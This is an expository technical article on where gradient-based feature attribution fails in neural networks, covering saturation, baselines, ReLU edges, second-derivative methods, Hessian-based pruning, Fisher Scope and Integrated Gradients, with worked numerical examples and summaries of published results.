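# Where gradient-based feature attribution fails in neural networks, and whether second derivatives help

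## What an attribution method computes, and what a gradient can miss

Feature attribution explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it contributed. These parts, or features, may be the pixels of an image, the tokens of a text (words or pieces of words) or the columns of a table. In most methods, a positive score means the feature raised the output and a negative score means it lowered it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) collects 56 papers that introduced a method. Many of the methods start from the gradient, which standard neural-network software already computes during training.

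A well-known image example comes from Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues' *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (2019), which examined a classifier that did well at recognising horses in photographs. The classifier used Fisher vectors, a statistical summary of an image's local features, rather than a deep neural network. A heatmap of the attribution scores for a horse picture highlighted a small tag in the lower left corner that named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures in the dataset had such a tag, and nobody had noticed. To check the heatmap, the researchers edited pictures. Cutting out the tag weakened the "horse" prediction, and pasting it onto a photograph of a Ferrari changed the prediction from "car" to "horse". Their method, layer-wise relevance propagation, passes the output score backwards through the model by fixed rules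 instead of using the plain gradient, but it also produces one score per pixel.

*The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models* (Nguyen, 2026) gives an example from text. Given a prompt to translate "The dog is black." into French, a language model produces "Le chien est noir." If only the words of the prompt can receive attribution for "noir", it concentrates on "black". But a language model produces one token at a time and takes its own earlier tokens as input, so "Le chien est" could receive attribution too. When Nguyen allowed that, those words received most of it. Both results are correct, because an attribution explains one number (here, the model's score for the token "noir") in terms of one chosen set of features, and choosing a different number or different features gives a different map.

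People use these scores mostly for debugging and auditing. Nguyen mentions engineers checking whether a false statement in a summary came from the source document or from the model's own earlier words, and safety researchers looking for the part of a prompt that set off a harmful answer. In medical imaging, Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, used attribution to find that an X-ray model represented scans of COVID patients as similar because of text annotations on the scans. A classifier built on that model reached 88.6% accuracy on the test set but wrongly flagged 40% of the COVID-free scans from one of the two data sources, a problem that is easy to miss if you check only the overall accuracy.

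### The gradient as a score

A model computes an output f from an input x with features x₁ to xₙ. The partial derivative of f with respect to one feature is the rate at which f changes when that feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. The gradient at x is the list of all n partial derivatives at that point. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes the gradient in a single backward pass through the network, however many features the input has.

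The plain gradient score, or saliency, is the value of each entry in this list, usually without its sign. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, brought it to deep image classifiers. Each colour pixel has three derivatives, one per colour channel, so they kept the largest and plotted the results as a saliency map. The map marks the pixels that need to change least to affect the class score most. These maps carry information about where objects are, even though the network had trained only on labels, never on object positions. The researchers used them to enter a 2013 localisation contest and had an error of 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which did train on positions.

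Text needs an extra step because words can't be changed by small amounts. A language model first turns each token into a long vector of numbers, called its embedding. Attribution methods take the gradient with respect to those numbers, then reduce each token's gradient vector to a single score, such as its length. *Jacobian Scopes* (Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues, 2026) applies this approach to the language model LLaMA-3.2. In its example, it attributes the model's prediction that a person was "liberal" to the token "Columbia", and the prediction "conservative" to "the South".

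Gradient times input multiplies each entry of the gradient, sign included, by the value of its feature. A linear model shows why. For f(x₁, x₂) = 3x₁ − 2x₂ + 1, the gradient is (3, −2) at every input, since its entries are the model's coefficients. At x₁ = 2, x₂ = 1, the output is 5, and gradient times input gives 3 · 2 = 6 for the first feature and −2 · 1 = −2 for the second. Setting only the first feature to zero lowers the output by 6, from 5 to −1, and setting only the second to zero raises it by 2. Setting both to zero lowers the output to 1, a drop of 4, which is the sum of the two scores. The scores are exact, and the only open question is whether zero is the right stand-in for an absent feature.

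Saliency measures how sensitive the output is to each feature, while gradient times input attempts to measure how much each feature contributes to it. For the same model, saliency is 3 for the first feature and 2 for the second, whatever the input. At x₁ = 0.1, x₂ = 1, it still ranks the first feature higher, although that feature adds only 0.3 to the output and the second subtracts 2.

Practitioners have long used the coefficients of linear models to measure feature importance. *Gradients of Counterfactuals* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2016) calls the gradient the natural analogue of these coefficients for deep networks. The analogy is limited because a deep network has a different gradient at almost every input, while a linear model has the same gradient everywhere.

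### The second-order term

How far can a gradient measured at one point be trusted elsewhere? The Taylor expansion gives the standard answer. It predicts the output at a changed input x + d from quantities measured at x:

f(x + d) = f(x) + gradient·d + ½ d·H·d + remainder

Here d is the change in the input, with one number per feature, and f(x) is the output before the change. The term gradient·d multiplies each feature's slope by that feature's change and adds up the products. If the function were linear, f(x) + gradient·d would give the new output exactly. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a textbook, describes this first-order approximation as the tangent plane at the input, good for very small changes. The term ½ d·H·d corrects for curvature. *Single Variable Calculus*, a chapter of the online textbook *Dive into Deep Learning*, explains that for one feature, the slope gives a straight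 line and the second derivative extends it to a parabola that follows the bend. The remainder is the part of the output that the slope and curvature at x don't capture. As the change shrinks, the remainder shrinks faster than the square of the change, but for a large change, such as removing a feature, it can be the largest term.

H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with a row and a column for each feature. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the function's slope along feature i changes as feature j changes. Diagonal entries describe how the function bends along a single feature, and off-diagonal entries describe interactions, where the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The Hessian also gives the bending in any direction v that combines several features. The function curves up or down in that direction at a rate of v·H·v divided by the squared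 length of v, according to lecture slides from the University of Toronto.

For example, the product f = x₁x₂ is 1 at the input (1, 1) and 0 when both features are 0, so there is 1 unit of credit to divide between them. The gradient at the input is (1, 1), so gradient times input gives each feature 1, for a total of 2. The Hessian H has zeros on the diagonal and ones off it. Going from the input to zero is the step d = (−1, −1), so gradient·d is −2 and ½ d·H·d is +1. Their sum is −1, the true change in f. The gradient term counts the joint effect twice, once for each feature, and the off-diagonal entries subtract the extra count.

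Gradient times input approximates the change in output as the input moves back to zero. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) derives its scores as the first-order terms of the Taylor expansion of that change, with the higher-order terms dropped. *Feature Attribution from First Principles* (Taimeskhanov and Garreau, 2025) bounds the effect of the dropped terms for smooth models with features between 0 and 1. The bound applies to attribution methods that meet a few common requirements: the scores add up to the change in output, a feature without any effect gets zero, the scores of a sum of models are the sums of their scores, and a small change to the model changes the scores only a little. With zero as the reference, any such method agrees with gradient times input up to an error proportional to the largest Hessian anywhere in the input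 range. For a linear model, the Hessian is zero and the methods coincide. The bound also grows with the number of features, so it allows large disagreements for an image with many thousands of them.

The slope term can also be zero by construction. Liu and colleagues wanted to know which tokens alter a language model's whole list of next-word probabilities, rather than the score of one word. The usual measure of such a shift, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when nothing changes and is never negative. It therefore has a minimum at "no change", where the slope is zero for every token, and the second-order term is the first that can be nonzero. Their Hessian took little computation because a formula gives its main component directly from the model's output.

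Computing the full Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives, usually takes a lot of computation. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so its Hessian has about 22.7 billion entries. Most methods instead compute the Hessian's product with one chosen vector, called a Hessian–vector product, which takes a second backward pass and doesn't require forming the full matrix.

### ReLU, softplus and softmax

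A neural network alternates linear steps, in which each unit adds up weighted inputs, with a simple non-linear function. Many networks use ReLU (rectified linear unit), which outputs max(z, 0). It leaves positive inputs unchanged and turns negative ones into zero, so its slope is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. At z = 0 the function has a corner and no defined slope, but Dive into Deep Learning notes that backpropagation must still return a number there.

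An input to a ReLU network switches some units on and leaves the rest off. While that pattern holds, each unit either passes its value through unchanged or outputs zero, so the network only multiplies by constants and adds, which makes it linear. A larger change to the input switches some units and moves it into a neighbouring region, where the network has a different linear formula and a different gradient. The graph of the network's output is therefore made of flat pieces that meet at sharp edges.

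A ReLU network's Hessian is zero inside a facet and doesn't exist on an edge, even though the function bends over longer distances. The usual fix is to replace ReLU with softplus, log(1 + e^z), which rounds off the corner and stays close to ReLU elsewhere (at z = 5 it gives 5.007). Softplus has a second derivative everywhere, with a peak of ¼ at z = 0. Language models built on attention are less affected because attention contains softmax, which is smooth.

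Most classifiers also apply softmax at the output. It turns the raw class scores, or logits, into probabilities, where the probability of class c is e^(z_c) divided by the sum of e^z over all classes. In a language model, the classes are the tokens of the vocabulary. Because softmax is curved, the probabilities of a ReLU network have a non-zero Hessian even though its logits don't. The choice between logits and probabilities also affects the gradient. A probability p has slope p(1 − p) with respect to its own logit, which is about 0.01 at p = 0.99, so a confident prediction shrinks every feature's gradient. Simonyan and colleagues used the logits, and pointed out that a class's probability can rise merely because the scores of other classes fall.

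### Flat regions, baselines and sudden jumps

An attribution is faithful to the degree that its scores match what the model's output depends on. A faithful attribution can still look wrong to a person: the heatmap on the source tag looked absurd, but it correctly showed what the model relied on. Most tests of faithfulness change or delete the high-scoring features and record how the output changes. Gradient-based scores fail for three main reasons: the function may be flat at the input, the scores may depend on a baseline, and the gradient may change abruptly.

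Saturation occurs in flat regions, where the gradient is near zero although a larger change to the input would change the output. Sarpong and Commey illustrate it with f = 1 − e^(−5x). The output rises from 0 to 0.993 between x = 0 and x = 1, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input attributes about 3% of that rise to the model's only feature. In a real network, the small remaining gradient may also be concentrated on the wrong features. Sundararajan and colleagues took a photograph that Google's Inception network labelled "reflex camera" with a score of 0.9938. Most of the high-gradient pixels were to the left of the camera or above it. When they blacked out parts of those areas, the score rose slightly, to 0.9966.

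A baseline is the reference input that stands for the absence of the features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. A feature's contribution has to be measured relative to a baseline, even in the linear model above. If the baseline moves from (0, 0) to (1, 0), the first feature's score drops from 6 to 3 with no change in the model. Saliency has no baseline. Gradient times input always uses a baseline of zero, so a black pixel with value 0 gets a score of 0 however much the output depends on its being black. Path methods such as Integrated Gradients add up gradients on the way from a baseline to the input, so they can pick up nonzero gradients along the path even when the gradient at the input is zero, but the user has to choose the baseline.

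The third failure comes from the edges between facets. A network can compute the larger of two numbers as x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂). The output is 1 at both (1.00, 0.99) and (0.99, 1.00), but the gradient is (1, 0) at the first point and (0, 1) at the second. Changing each feature by one hundredth has moved all the credit from one to the other. Deep networks have enormous numbers of these edges, and Sarpong and Commey describe their gradients as similar to white noise, an effect that grows with depth. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), a textbook, likewise calls raw saliency maps noisy. An attacker can exploit this by making nearly invisible edits to an image that rearrange the map but barely change the prediction. The Hessian is the rate at which the gradient changes, so a large Hessian is a sign of this instability in a smooth network, but not in a ReLU network, where the gradient jumps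 at the edge and the Hessian is zero on both sides.

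## Small functions where the gradient is zero, and what second derivatives show there

Saturation leaves the gradient near zero, so a natural fix is to include the second-order term of the Taylor expansion. Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, write that second-order methods "remain informative even when gradients vanish". Whether they do depends on why the gradient is near zero, as functions of just one or two features can show.

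Each row of the table starts at one point and takes one step d. The first-order estimate of the change in output is gradient·d, and the second-order estimate adds ½ d·H·d.

| Function and starting point | Gradient | Second derivative | Step | True change | First-order estimate | Second-order estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x² at 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| x₁x₂ at (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 1 (cross term only) | (2, 3) | 6 | 0 | 6 |
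| ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2) at (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 | (2.1, 0) | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Softplus at −10 | 0.000045 | 0.000045 | 12 | 2.13 | 0.0005 | 0.004 |
| Softplus at −1 | 0.269 | 0.197 | 1 | 0.380 | 0.269 | 0.367 |
| log p at p = 0.999 | 0.001 | −0.001 | −10 | −3.14 | −0.01 | −0.06 |

For softplus, the first derivative is s = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), a number between 0 and 1, and the second derivative is s(1 − s). In the last row, p is the softmax probability of one of two classes. The step changes the margin, which is that class's logit minus the other's.

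### Stationary points

A stationary point is a point where the gradient is zero, such as the bottom of the parabola x². The second derivative there is 2, so the second-order estimate of the change in the function over a step of length d is ½ · 2 · d² = d². This is exact for a step of any length, because x² has no higher-order terms.

The gradient of x₁x₂ is also zero at the origin. Changing either feature alone leaves the output at 0, but changing both, to (2, 3), raises it to 6. The diagonal of the Hessian is zero and the cross derivative is 1, so the second-order estimate is 2 · 3 = 6, which is again exact. A method that computes only the diagonal to save time would give both features a score of zero.

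Second derivatives are still informative for these two functions. At some stationary points, such as x = 0 for x⁴, the second derivative is also zero, so higher derivatives are needed.

### Plateaus

Pramanik and colleagues use the third function, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), to argue for second derivatives. At the origin the unit's input is −2, so it is off and the gradient is (0, 0). Increasing the first feature to 2.1 switches the unit on and raises the output to 0.1, so the output does depend on that feature. But the Hessian and all higher derivatives at the origin are also zero, as they would be for a function that is 0 everywhere. Only a finite change to the input, or a path that crosses the line x₁ + x₂ = 2, can distinguish the two functions. Replacing ReLU with softplus would give a nonzero Hessian, but for a different function.

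A plateau is a region like this one, where the output is constant or nearly constant and all the derivatives are small. Every point on a perfectly flat plateau is stationary, as x = 0 is for x². But x² curves upward as soon as x leaves 0, while this function stays flat until the features add up to 2.

Smooth functions have plateaus too. At z = −10, the value of softplus, its slope and its second derivative are all about 0.000045. A step of 12 takes z to 2 and raises the output by 2.13. The gradient predicts a rise of 0.0005, and adding the curvature term increases the prediction to 0.004, which is still more than 500 times too small. Pramanik and colleagues give softplus far below zero as another case where gradients miss real influence, but the second derivative there misses nearly all of it as well.

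The second derivative of softplus, s(1 − s), is never larger than its slope, s, because s is between 0 and 1. As the slope shrinks towards zero, so does the second derivative. For a step of length d, the second-order estimate is at most 1 + d/2 times the first-order one. Adding higher-order terms doesn't help either, because the Taylor series of softplus at −10 converges only for steps shorter than about 10.5. For a step of 12, the estimates eventually get worse as terms are added.

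Pramanik and colleagues argue for curvature using a form of the Taylor expansion that evaluates the Hessian at an unspecified point between the start and end of the step. This form is exact for a smooth function, and if the gradient is zero, the whole change does come from curvature. The argument goes wrong because you can't find that point without already knowing the change you are trying to estimate. In the softplus example, the point is at about z = −3.46, where the second derivative is 0.030. A method that measures the Hessian at the input, z = −10, gets 0.000045, which is about 650 times smaller.

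In the softmax example, the same problem occurs at a classifier's output. As a function of the margin m, log p is −softplus(−m), which is the same curve rotated by 180 degrees. At p = 0.999, its slope is 1 − p = 0.001 and its second derivative is −p(1 − p), about −0.001. If removing a feature lowers the margin by 10, the probability falls from 0.999 to 0.043. The estimate from the gradient alone is 0.99, and adding the second derivative lowers it only to 0.94. Attributing the margin instead of log p removes this plateau without extra computation, but it doesn't remove any plateaus inside the network.

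### Shoulders

Between a plateau and a steady slope, a function usually has a shoulder, where it bends and its first and second derivatives are both sizeable. The point z = −1 is on the shoulder of softplus. For a step of 1 from there, the gradient underestimates the change by 29%, and adding the curvature term reduces the error to 3%.

The second-order estimate only works when the step is short compared with the width of the bend. About 90% of the change in softplus's slope happens between −3 and 3, and outside that range the function is nearly straight. The second-order estimate is a parabola, so its slope keeps increasing. For a step of 20 from z = −1, the true rise is 18.7. The gradient estimate is 5.4 and the second-order estimate is 44.7, so adding curvature roughly doubles the error.

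Curvature is therefore most useful when the gradient is zero because the function is turning, and least useful when the function has gone flat, as it does in saturation. In two settings, however, the first-order term vanishes because the problem is set up at a turning point.

### Pruning at a trained minimum

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by deleting some of its weights. The function is now the training error, and its variables are the weights. Training adjusts the weights until the error stops falling, so the trained network should be close to a minimum, where the gradient with respect to the weights is about zero.

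Le Cun, Denker and Solla built a pruning method on this in *Optimal Brain Damage* (1990). Deleting a weight w means taking a step of −w, so the second-order estimate of the rise in error is ½·h·w², where h is the weight's entry on the diagonal of the Hessian. They called this estimate the weight's saliency, which is different from the gradient saliency shown in image maps. A weight of 2 with h = 0.01 has a saliency of 0.02, while a weight of 0.5 with h = 1 has a saliency of 0.125, so by this estimate deleting the smaller weight would raise the error about six times as much.

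The formula omits the gradient, the cross terms between weights, and everything beyond second order. Omitting the cross terms made the method practical. The full Hessian of the network, which had about 2,600 parameters, would have had 6.5 million entries, while computing the diagonal takes about as much work as computing the gradient.

Le Cun and colleagues tested the method on a network that recognised handwritten digits. Deleting the parameters with the lowest saliency raised the error much less than deleting the smallest parameters. The sum of the saliencies also predicted the rise in error well, up to about 800 deletions, or 30% of the parameters. Beyond that, the prediction no longer matched the actual error. They attributed this to the cross terms, which matter more as more parameters are deleted, and to higher-order terms, which matter more once the deletions reach larger parameters.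 When they retrained the network after the deletions, they could remove about 60% of the parameters with almost no loss of performance. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, kept the cross terms and reported that Optimal Brain Damage often removes the wrong weights.

*Sparsity in Deep Learning* (2021), a survey of pruning, lists the assumptions behind this kind of estimate: a negligible gradient, a small step, and a Hessian that stays constant along the step. The last assumption fails badly in the softplus example above, where the second derivative rises from 0.000045 to its peak of 0.25 along the step.

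The gradient isn't quite negligible in practice. *WoodFisher* (2020) reports that adding the first-order term can improve the pruning of a fully trained image classifier. Even where the gradient is zero, it is zero only on average over the training examples, because the positive and negative first-order terms of single examples cancel. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (2016) therefore averages the absolute values of these terms, which doesn't require a Hessian.

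This limits what we can learn from pruning about feature attribution, which explains one output at a time and takes derivatives with respect to the input. Training adjusts the weights, not the inputs, so we have no reason to expect an input to be at a minimum. When a confident classifier has a tiny input gradient, the input is more likely to be on a plateau.

The formula is still used for pruning. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Jang, Lee et al., 2026) applied it to language models with billions of weights, replacing h with a running average of squared gradients that Adam, a standard training algorithm, already keeps. It removed 99% of the weights of LLaMA-2-7B and reached a perplexity of 19.67 on a standard text (lower is better, since perplexity measures prediction error). The best of the older methods it retrained under the same budget reached 35.53, and the full model has 5.47. It also removed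 the weights gradually and trained the model in between, so the result doesn't isolate the contribution of curvature. Gradual removal probably helps the formula too, since each step is short and the training in between can bring the gradient back towards zero.

### The KL divergence from the current prediction

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence justifies using squared first derivatives in place of a second derivative. The divergence between the current probabilities p and new probabilities q is the sum of p·log(p/q) over all the classes. Its minimum is at q = p, so the current prediction is always a stationary point, even in an untrained network.

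The Hessian at that point is the Fisher information. For the logits of a softmax, *Beyond Softmax* (2025) derives its entries as pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) on the diagonal and −pᵢpⱼ off it, using only first derivatives. Each entry is the product of two slopes of a class's log-probability, one for each of the entry's two logits, averaged over the classes with the model's own probabilities as weights. With two classes, the slope with respect to the margin is 1 − p for the first class and −p for the second, so the average square is p(1 − p)² + (1 − p)p², or p(1 − p). At p = 0.5 that is 0.25, so a change of 1 in the margin should give a KL divergence of ½ · 0.25 = 0.125, compared with the true value of 0.120.

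This still holds when a whole network sits between the input and the logits. By the chain rule, the Hessian of the KL divergence with respect to the input has two parts. One combines the Fisher information with the network's first derivatives. The other multiplies the network's second derivatives by the gradient of the KL divergence with respect to the logits, which is zero. The first part is therefore the exact Hessian, and there is no need to differentiate the network twice. Pruning methods often use the same shortcut for the training error, where it is only an approximation. *Revisiting Loss Modelling for Unstructured Pruning* (2020) notes that Optimal Brain Damage uses this approximation in practice.

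*CoCurve* (Gong, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) combined the two settings. It pruned whole attention heads and groups of feed-forward units from language models, and measured the damage as the KL divergence from the unpruned model's predictions. This makes the first-order term zero even if training has not converged. It also kept the cross terms, and for an 8-billion-parameter model, removing each of 768 units once was enough to estimate the interactions of all 294,528 pairs. Because it used the measured change in the logits after each removal instead of a derivative, a unit can get a high score even if the model is flat around its current state. With 30% of Llama-3.1-8B pruned and no retraining, perplexity was 21.6, compared with 26.6 for the next best method.

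### Jacobian Scopes

Liu and colleagues' method, Fisher Scope, uses the Fisher information to score the tokens of a prompt. It works on the model's last hidden state y, a list of numbers that a matrix W turns into logits. The Fisher information with respect to y is Wᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)W, where p is the vector of predicted probabilities and diag(p) is the matrix with p on its diagonal. The method uses this matrix to find the direction in which a small push to y changes the whole prediction most. A token's score is the furthest that a small change of fixed size to its embedding could push y in that direction. This depends on the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of y with respect to the embedding, and one backward pass gives the scores of all the tokens.

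In LLaMA-3.2 1B, the top direction accounts for only about 37% of the total sensitivity on average, so keeping just that direction discards much of the matrix. But using 256 directions improved the results only slightly and took 256 times as many backward passes.

Scoring the whole prediction is useful when there is no single right next word. Liu and colleagues had LLaMA-3.2 3B translate lines from Dante's *Inferno*. For "mondo", the model was confident in "world", and Fisher Scope attributed the prediction to that one Italian word. For a phrase without a word-for-word equivalent, the model spread its probability over several possible next words, and Fisher Scope spread the scores over several source words.

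However, Fisher information also has a plateau. It equals p(1 − p), which is about 0.001 at p = 0.999, the same size as the second derivative of log p. If the margin falls by 10, the KL divergence estimated from the Fisher information is 0.05, but the true value is 3.13. In a larger vocabulary, every entry of the softmax's Fisher matrix also goes to zero as one token's probability approaches 1.

Fisher Scope avoids part of this problem because it keeps the direction and drops its size, which is the same for every token in the prompt. When there are only two possible next tokens, the direction is the difference between their rows in W, whatever p is. Each prompt token's score is then proportional to the length of the ordinary gradient of the logit margin, so this second-order method ranks the prompt tokens exactly as a first-order method would. With more possible next tokens, the two rankings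 can differ, but Liu and colleagues acknowledge that Fisher Scope always treats the network itself as linear. If a prompt token's influence appears only beyond a flat region inside the network, its score will still be too low.

To test the scores, they replaced the top 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zeros and recorded how far the log-probability of the correct next token fell. They compared the best of their three Scopes with the better of gradient times input and Integrated Gradients in each of the 12 combinations of six models and two datasets. A Scope did better in ten, one comparison was inconclusive, and Integrated Gradients did better on translation with Gemma-3 4B. When they replaced the tokens with padding instead of zeros, a Scope came first or tied for first in all 12.

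These wins are weak evidence that curvature helps. Fisher Scope had six of the ten, some by small margins, such as an average fall of 1.32 against 1.28 for gradient times input on LLaMA-3.2 1B. The other four were for Temperature Scope, which uses only the first-order gradient of the hidden state's length, a measure of the model's confidence. On one dataset with Qwen2.5 3B, Temperature Scope scored 1.55, Fisher Scope 1.41 and gradient times input 1.39, so choosing a different output to explain helped much more than adding curvature.

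## Integrated Gradients on a saturated output

Derivatives at a single point can't reveal what lies beyond a plateau, but gradients from a series of points can. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, built the method Integrated Gradients on this idea. It draws a straight line from a baseline x′ to the input x, computes the gradient along the line, and gives feature i the score

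IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ(x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The integral is the output's average slope with respect to the feature along the line, and the factor in front is the feature's change from baseline to input. With a baseline of zero, gradient times input has the same form but uses the slope at the input instead of the average.

For ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 2), every derivative at the origin is zero. On the line from (0, 0) to (2.1, 0), the first feature's slope is 0 until x₁ = 2 and 1 after that, so its average is 0.1/2.1. Integrated Gradients multiplies this average by 2.1, the change in x₁, and gets 0.1, the true change in the output. For x₁x₂ at (1, 1), the gradient at each point (α, α) on the line from zero is also (α, α), which averages to ½ for each feature. Gradient times input gave each feature 1, and correcting the total required the Hessian.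 Integrated Gradients gets the correct total from first derivatives alone, because it averages the gradient over the whole line and so accounts for how it changes.

### Completeness and the other axioms

Completeness means that the scores add up to f(x) − f(x′). If h(α) is the output at position α on the line, then by the chain rule its slope h′(α) is the sum over all features of (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂f/∂xᵢ. Integrating h′ from 0 to 1 gives h(1) − h(0), the total change in output, and integrating each term of the sum gives one feature's score. Kinks in a ReLU network normally don't matter, because the line crosses them at isolated points that add nothing to the integral. The same argument works for a curved path, so all path methods have this property.

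Sundararajan and colleagues started from axioms because they distrusted the available tests of attribution methods. If changing some pixels lowers a network's output, the reason may be only that the network never saw such an image in training. One axiom, sensitivity, requires a feature to get a nonzero score if it is the only difference between the input and the baseline and the outputs differ. The plain gradient violates this for f = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), which rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and then stays flat, so the gradient at x = 2 is 0. With a baseline of x = 0, Integrated Gradients multiplies the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2, for a score of 1. Completeness, which requires the scores to sum to the change in output, guarantees sensitivity because a single changed feature must receive the whole change.

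Implementation invariance requires an attribution method to give the same scores to any two networks that compute the same function. For example, ReLU(ReLU(x₁) − 1 − ReLU(x₂)) and ReLU(ReLU(x₁ − 1) − ReLU(x₂)) have the same output for every input. At (3, 1), with a baseline of zero, Integrated Gradients gives both networks the scores 1.5 and −0.5, while layer-wise relevance propagation gives them different scores. Methods that use only the function's gradients satisfy implementation invariance automatically.

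Two more axioms, zero scores for unused features and linearity, help to narrow the choice of method. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions* (2022) illustrates linearity with a group of models that vote, where a feature's score for the group should be the weighted sum of its scores for the members. Only path methods and averages over several paths satisfy these two axioms together with completeness and implementation invariance, according to a theorem from the economics of cost sharing. Among single paths, only the straight line always gives equal scores to two features that have the same role and the same values.

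For min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3), Integrated Gradients gives the whole output of 1 to the first feature, because x₁ is smaller along the whole straight line from the baseline. The Shapley value switches features on one at a time and averages over every order, which gives each feature ½. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that the choice between the two answers is somewhat subjective. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) derives Integrated Gradients from several other sets of axioms, but Sarpong and Commey point out that each derivation fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

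### Numerical error

Software approximates the integral by a sum over m points. The original version is a right-hand sum, which divides the line into m equal steps and uses the gradient at the end of each.

Take f(x) = σ(5x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2. The output rises from 0.5 to 0.99995, but the slope at x = 2 is only 0.00023. Since there is only one feature, its correct score under completeness is the full change in output, 0.49995.

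| Steps in the right-hand sum | Score |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00045 |
| 10 | 0.375 |
| 50 | 0.475 |
| 100 | 0.487 |

With one step, Integrated Gradients is gradient times input. With ten steps, the sum still misses a quarter of the change in output because it leaves out the gradient at the baseline, where the slope is steepest (1.25). Taking the gradient at the middle of each step instead gives 0.49996 with the same ten steps.

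Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the sum within 5% of the integral, though a translation network needed 100 to 1,000. They recommend checking that the scores add up to the change in output, and adding steps if they don't. This check is useful, but it can miss errors in different features that cancel in the total.

### Saturation in the Inception network

In *Gradients of Counterfactuals*, Sundararajan and colleagues measured how common saturation was in Inception. They scaled the brightness of 30 random ImageNet photographs from black (α = 0) to normal (α = 1). The predicted class's score flattened out for every picture, and for most of them by α = 0.2. The logits and the activations of the inner layers also flattened, so softmax was not the only cause. Some pictures saturated at a final probability well below 1.

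In the camera photograph, the pixels with the largest gradients lay on the camera at low brightness. As the brightness rose, the largest gradients shifted to the area above the camera, although by then the score was hardly changing. The stray pixels in the plain gradient map therefore came from the end of the line where the score was nearly flat.

They also found saturation in a language model. Given "the shareholders claimed more", the model predicted "than" with probability 0.53. The plain gradient gave "more" a score of −0.0009, while Integrated Gradients gave it 0.66.

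In 82 of 100 pictures, Integrated Gradients also put a larger share of its scores inside hand-drawn boxes around the objects than the plain gradient did. The average advantage was 8.4 percentage points. This gain is fairly modest for a method that includes the steep part of the path, and the flat part is one reason it wasn't larger.

### What the flat part of the path adds

The slope of the output along the path is a sum of one term per feature. It can be close to zero because every term is small, or because large positive and negative terms cancel. In the second case, the output stays flat while individual scores keep growing in magnitude.

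*Guided Integrated Gradients* (Kapishnikov et al., 2021) describes this in an image classifier. For one picture, the output barely changed after α = 0.3, yet the gradients stayed large. They also pointed in similar directions from step to step, so their effects accumulated instead of averaging out.

Miglani, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020), in *Investigating Saturation Effects in Integrated Gradients*, measured how much this matters. They cut the path at the first point where the logit had completed 90% of its rise, and computed the scores from each part separately. By completeness, the scores from the flat part add up to only 10% of the change in output. But their absolute size was larger than that of the scores from the rising part, on average over 2,500 ImageNet pictures:

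| Network | α at the cut | Absolute size of flat-part scores, relative to rising part | Similarity of full map to rising part | Similarity of full map to flat part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v3 | 0.28 | 2.5 | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.38 | 1.8 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| VGG-19 | 0.49 | 1.8 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

Similarity is the cosine between two maps, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for unrelated ones. In all three networks, the finished map was more similar to the flat part's map than to the rising part's. Even when the flat part was counted only from 99% of the rise onward, its scores in Inception-v3 were 1.6 times as large as the rising part's. Miglani and colleagues attribute this to the length of the flat part, but that can't be the whole reason in VGG-19, where the two parts are about equally long.

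They then deleted pixels in order of score, once from the highest down and once from the lowest up, and measured the area between the two output curves. A larger area means a better ranking. In Inception-v3, dropping the flat part of the path increased the area a little, from 0.249 for the full path to 0.284 for the rising part alone. The flat part alone gave 0.157, and the order was the same in the other two networks. Pixel scores from the rising part also changed less when the researchers added slight noise to the picture.

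Gradients can be informative even where the output is flat along the path. For f = x₁ − x₂, the output is 0 everywhere on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Integrated Gradients gives x₁ a score of 1 and x₂ a score of −1. Both scores are right, because at (1, 1) setting x₁ to 0 lowers the output by 1 and setting x₂ to 0 raises it by 1.

### Changing the path or the weights

Guided Integrated Gradients, a method by Kapishnikov and colleagues, replaces the straight path with one that depends on the gradients. At each step, it considers the pixels that haven't reached their final values and changes only the tenth with the smallest gradients. Leaving pixels with large gradients until later is meant to keep the path away from regions where irrelevant gradients are high.

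Integrated Decision Gradients (Walker, Jha and colleagues, 2023) keeps the straight-line path but multiplies each gradient by the slope of the output along that path, so flat stretches count for little or nothing.

The newest variant, ERIG, comes from *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (Myana, Jha and Wu, 2026). At each small step, it divides the change in output among the features using a softmax of their squared gradients. Feature i, with gradient gᵢ, gets the share e^(gᵢ²/τ) / Σⱼ e^(gⱼ²/τ). A higher temperature τ spreads the credit more evenly, and Myana and colleagues recommend τ = 3. For a given amount of weight on sensitive features, this is the most even way to divide the credit.

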